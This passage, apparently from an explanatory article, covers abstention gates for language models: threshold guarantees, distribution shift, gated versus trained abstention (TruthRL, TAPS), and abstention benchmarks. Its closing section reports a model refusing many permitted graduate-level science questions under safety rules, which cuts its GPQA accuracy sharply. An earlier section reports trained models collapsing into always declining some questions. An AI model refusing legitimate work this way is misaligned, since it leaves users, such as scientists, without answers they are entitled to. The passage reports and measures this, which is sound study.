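| Answers both given and wrong, as a share of all questions | 24 |
| Given answers, with one threshold chosen in advance | 4 |
| Given answers, with 20 candidate thresholds | 2 |

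The limit in the first row holds on average over all the sets of 500 examples that an operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too loose. The confidence bound in the second and third rows gives stronger assurance because it holds for at least 95% of such sets, but it requires a stricter threshold when examples are few. A simpler bound that Dong and Shinnou also offer, $F/m + \sqrt{\ln(1/\gamma)/2m}$, could not certify a 5% error rate in this example even if all 200 answers were right, because the second term alone is 8.7%.

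The paper's proof requires the operator to fix the candidate thresholds before seeing the results. Its step-by-step algorithm instead tries every score in the example set as a threshold and leaves out the division by $K$, so the proof doesn't cover it. An operator who wants the guarantee should use the procedure in the proof.

Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, apply the same type of bound to quotations from the Qur'an and Hadith, which models sometimes misquote. Their gate, which needs no retraining, combines seven sets of model judgements on each quotation and abstains when too many of them disagree with the majority. When the gate withheld 44% of judgements on a development set, the rest were 94% accurate.

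None of these guarantees improves the score. If a model repeats so many of its errors that no threshold can meet the limit, Dong and Shinnou's method will correctly report this, given enough examples. The guarantee also depends on the examples being graded correctly. If a language model grades them and accepts vague or incomplete answers as correct, it lowers the measured error rate without improving the answers.

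### When new questions differ from the examples

All these methods assume exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled a new question in among the examples, no one could tell which question was new. The assumption fails easily, because operators collect examples before launch and users then ask about other things.

Suppose 90% of the examples concern well-known subjects, where the system answers 2% of questions wrongly, and 10% concern obscure ones, where it answers 32% wrongly. The overall rate is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 32\% = 5\%$, so the threshold passes. If half of the users' questions are about obscure subjects, the rate rises to 17% with the same model and threshold. Even before this change, people who asked about obscure subjects got far more wrong answers than the limit suggests, because the guarantee covers only the average error rate across all questions.

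Changing the model version or the sampling temperature can also break the assumption. Dong and Shinnou's proof requires both to stay fixed. In a system with retrieval, changing the document collection may have the same effect. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds on separate examples, much as conformal methods do, but claims no guarantee for data that differ from those examples.

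An operator can detect the problem by grading a random sample of live answers and recomputing the threshold from time to time. Setting a separate threshold for each subject protects people who ask about hard subjects, if each subject has enough examples. To certify with 95% confidence that the error rate for one subject at one threshold is below 5%, the operator needs to check at least 59 answers the model gave and find no errors.

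### An outside gate compared with trained abstention

Instead of filtering answers, developers can train a model to say "I don't know". R-Tuning does this with written examples. In the version Zhang and colleagues tested, each training question comes with the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the starting model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it had not. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several replies to each question and learns from their scores. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. UCPO, a later method, uses the same three outcomes but adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds.

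Trained models often look better than gated ones, but training can improve a model in two ways. It may get better at choosing what to withhold, or it may simply answer more questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing systems at the same coverage $c$. Let $r_0$ be the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. The risk afterwards is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

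Answering ability, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions the system answers. Distinguishing ability, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model had answered wrongly. An outside gate doesn't change answers, so its $G_{\text{ans}}$ is 0.

Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and two systems built on it, one gated and one trained to abstain, each answer 700 and withhold 300. The original model got 250 of the withheld questions wrong in both cases, so $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 83% for both. The gated system has 150 errors left among its 700 answers, a risk of 21.4%. If training also corrects 60 of the wrong answers and makes 20 of the correct ones wrong, the trained system has 110 errors left and a risk of 15.7%, which is lower only because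 its answers improved.

Zhang and colleagues found almost this pattern when three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answered three collections of factual questions from memory. They set each gate to the same coverage as TruthRL and averaged the results over the nine combinations of model and collection.

| System | Share of withheld questions that were originally wrong | Answering ability |
|---|---|---|
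| Gate on average token log-probability | 59.5% | 0 |
| Gate on P(True) | 74.8% | 0 |
| Gate on semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

Semantic entropy, which needed no training, was as precise as TruthRL at withholding wrong answers. TruthRL had the lower risk, 26.9% compared with 31.3%, because it answered more questions correctly. The comparison is limited because it counts a question as properly withheld if the starting model got it wrong. TruthRL might have learned the answers to some of those questions, but it gave no answers that would show this.

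The natural next step is to train a model only to answer correctly and then add a gate that decides which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select, or TAPS. During training, a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1, so trying to answer never scores worse than abstaining. The gate then uses semantic entropy or a probe of the trained model's hidden states. The table gives each system's average risk at the same coverage as the trained method at the top of the column.

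| System | R-Tuning's coverage | TruthRL's coverage | UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained abstention method | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Starting model, semantic-entropy gate | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
| Starting model, probe gate | 24.8% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| TAPS, semantic-entropy gate | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| TAPS, probe gate | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

A gate on the untrained model was better than R-Tuning and UCPO. Across three versions of TruthRL that rewarded abstaining differently, TAPS with a probe had a risk 1.5 percentage points lower on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. When TAPS used semantic entropy instead of a probe, the difference was only 0.2 points.

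The 1.5-point difference comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. On that model, TAPS with a probe had a risk 5 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two models, TAPS's average risk was 0.3 points higher. These results suggest that the two approaches are about equally accurate on small models and short factual questions, though TAPS may have an advantage on models that reason.

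Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting, but in Llama 3.1 8B it often made semantic entropy, P(True) and token probabilities much worse at ranking answers. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after the training. An operator who updates a model should therefore refit or at least retest the gate, and a probe requires a new set of graded answers each time.

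### Why a trained threshold is hard to move

An operator can change an outside gate's coverage by changing one number, its threshold. With trained abstention, the reward for abstaining should also control coverage. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention $r$, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right is above $(1+r)/2$. The table compares the thresholds this formula gives with the coverage of separately trained TruthRL models.

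| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 73.9% | 79.1% | 38.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 72.7% | 78.1% | 43.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 72.7% | 76.7% | 45.5% |

Tripling the threshold hardly changed how often the Qwen models answered, and Llama answered more questions when abstaining scored higher. In eight of the nine combinations of model and collection, the share of questions answered differed by less than 5 percentage points across the three versions. When abstaining scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly everything. At −0.9, which implies a threshold of 5%, the share it answered dropped abruptly, close to its level in the other settings.

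The training method probably explains this. TruthRL scores each reply relative to the other replies to the same question, and the standard version of this method divides the differences by their spread. If a model gives four wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention is reinforced equally whether its reward is −0.9 or +0.5, because the division removes the size of the gap between its reward and that of the wrong answers. The exact reward for abstaining matters only when the replies include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

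Zhang and colleagues also cite Che and colleagues (2026), who attribute the collapse towards cautious behaviour to vanishing training signals. This would happen when a model abstains in all five attempts at a question, since every attempt earns the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. Once a model has learned to decline a question every time, it may therefore never learn to answer it.

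Adding a gate to a model that already abstains can withhold more answers, but it can't recover the ones the model never gave. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but TAPS did better near TruthRL's own coverage.

Some evidence supports training a model to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* cites a study by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) in which models trained for one particular penalty beat an outside threshold when the penalty was high. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly. Training may therefore suit an operator who faces one fixed, severe penalty for errors and can train a separate model for it. An operator who serves several groups of users, or expects the penalty to change, has more reason to keep the decision outside the model.

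### How often current models abstain

Two kinds of test measure whether models abstain when they should. AbstentionBench (2025) uses questions that have no answer, so a model should always abstain. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions that do have answers, so a model should abstain only if it would get the question wrong.

The AA-Omniscience index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the cost rule with $t = 0.5$. At its launch in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an index of 67 and 79% of answers right. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had an index of 43 and 67% of answers right in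 an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis. The other rows below follow from these numbers.

| Share of all questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% | 79% |
| Wrong | 24% | 12% |
| Declined or only partly answered | 9% | 9% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 73% | 57% |

When Fable 5.2 could not give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. It improved greatly on Fable 5.1, but it doesn't decline more often. It answers more questions correctly, so there are fewer left for it to get wrong.

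Whether this is good enough depends on the penalty for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 points, Fable 5.2 would score $79 - 3 \times 12 = 43$ and Fable 5.1 would score −5. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score −29, which is worse than a system that never answers. An operator facing a penalty that high would need an additional gate even for the highest-scoring model.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The rate is easy to misread because a small model can achieve a very low one by declining almost every question. In the earlier results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

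Models that answer rarely signal doubt in their wording. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. The models also tended to guess what an incomplete question meant. Of 471 answers to questions that left out necessary context, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned what was missing, and 52% of the answers to such questions were wrong. In many of these cases, it would have been better to ask the user what they meant than to answer or abstain.

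### What unnecessary refusals cost

Each right answer that a gate withholds costs the user the point it would have earned. If a share $q$ of the withheld answers would have been wrong, withholding them pays on average when

$$q \cdot \frac{t}{1-t} > 1 - q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t > 1 - q.$$

About 85% of the answers that the semantic-entropy gate withheld in Zhang and colleagues' study were wrong, so the gate is useful to anyone whose threshold is above 15%. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 64% of the hedged answers were wrong, so a gate that withheld all of them would be useful only above a threshold of 36%. These figures are averages over all the withheld answers. The answers closest to the threshold are more likely to be right than the rest, so a gate can be useful overall and still withhold too many answers.

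Abstaining also reduces a model's usefulness more in some subjects than in others. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI, in which questions that Claude Fable 5 refused went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 refused because of safety rules, not doubt about the answer, but the user gets no answer either way. Counting the refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th.

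The second model therefore correctly answered about 38% of the GPQA questions after Fable 5 refused them. A scientist using Fable 5 alone would have received none of those answers, while most other users would have noticed almost no difference.
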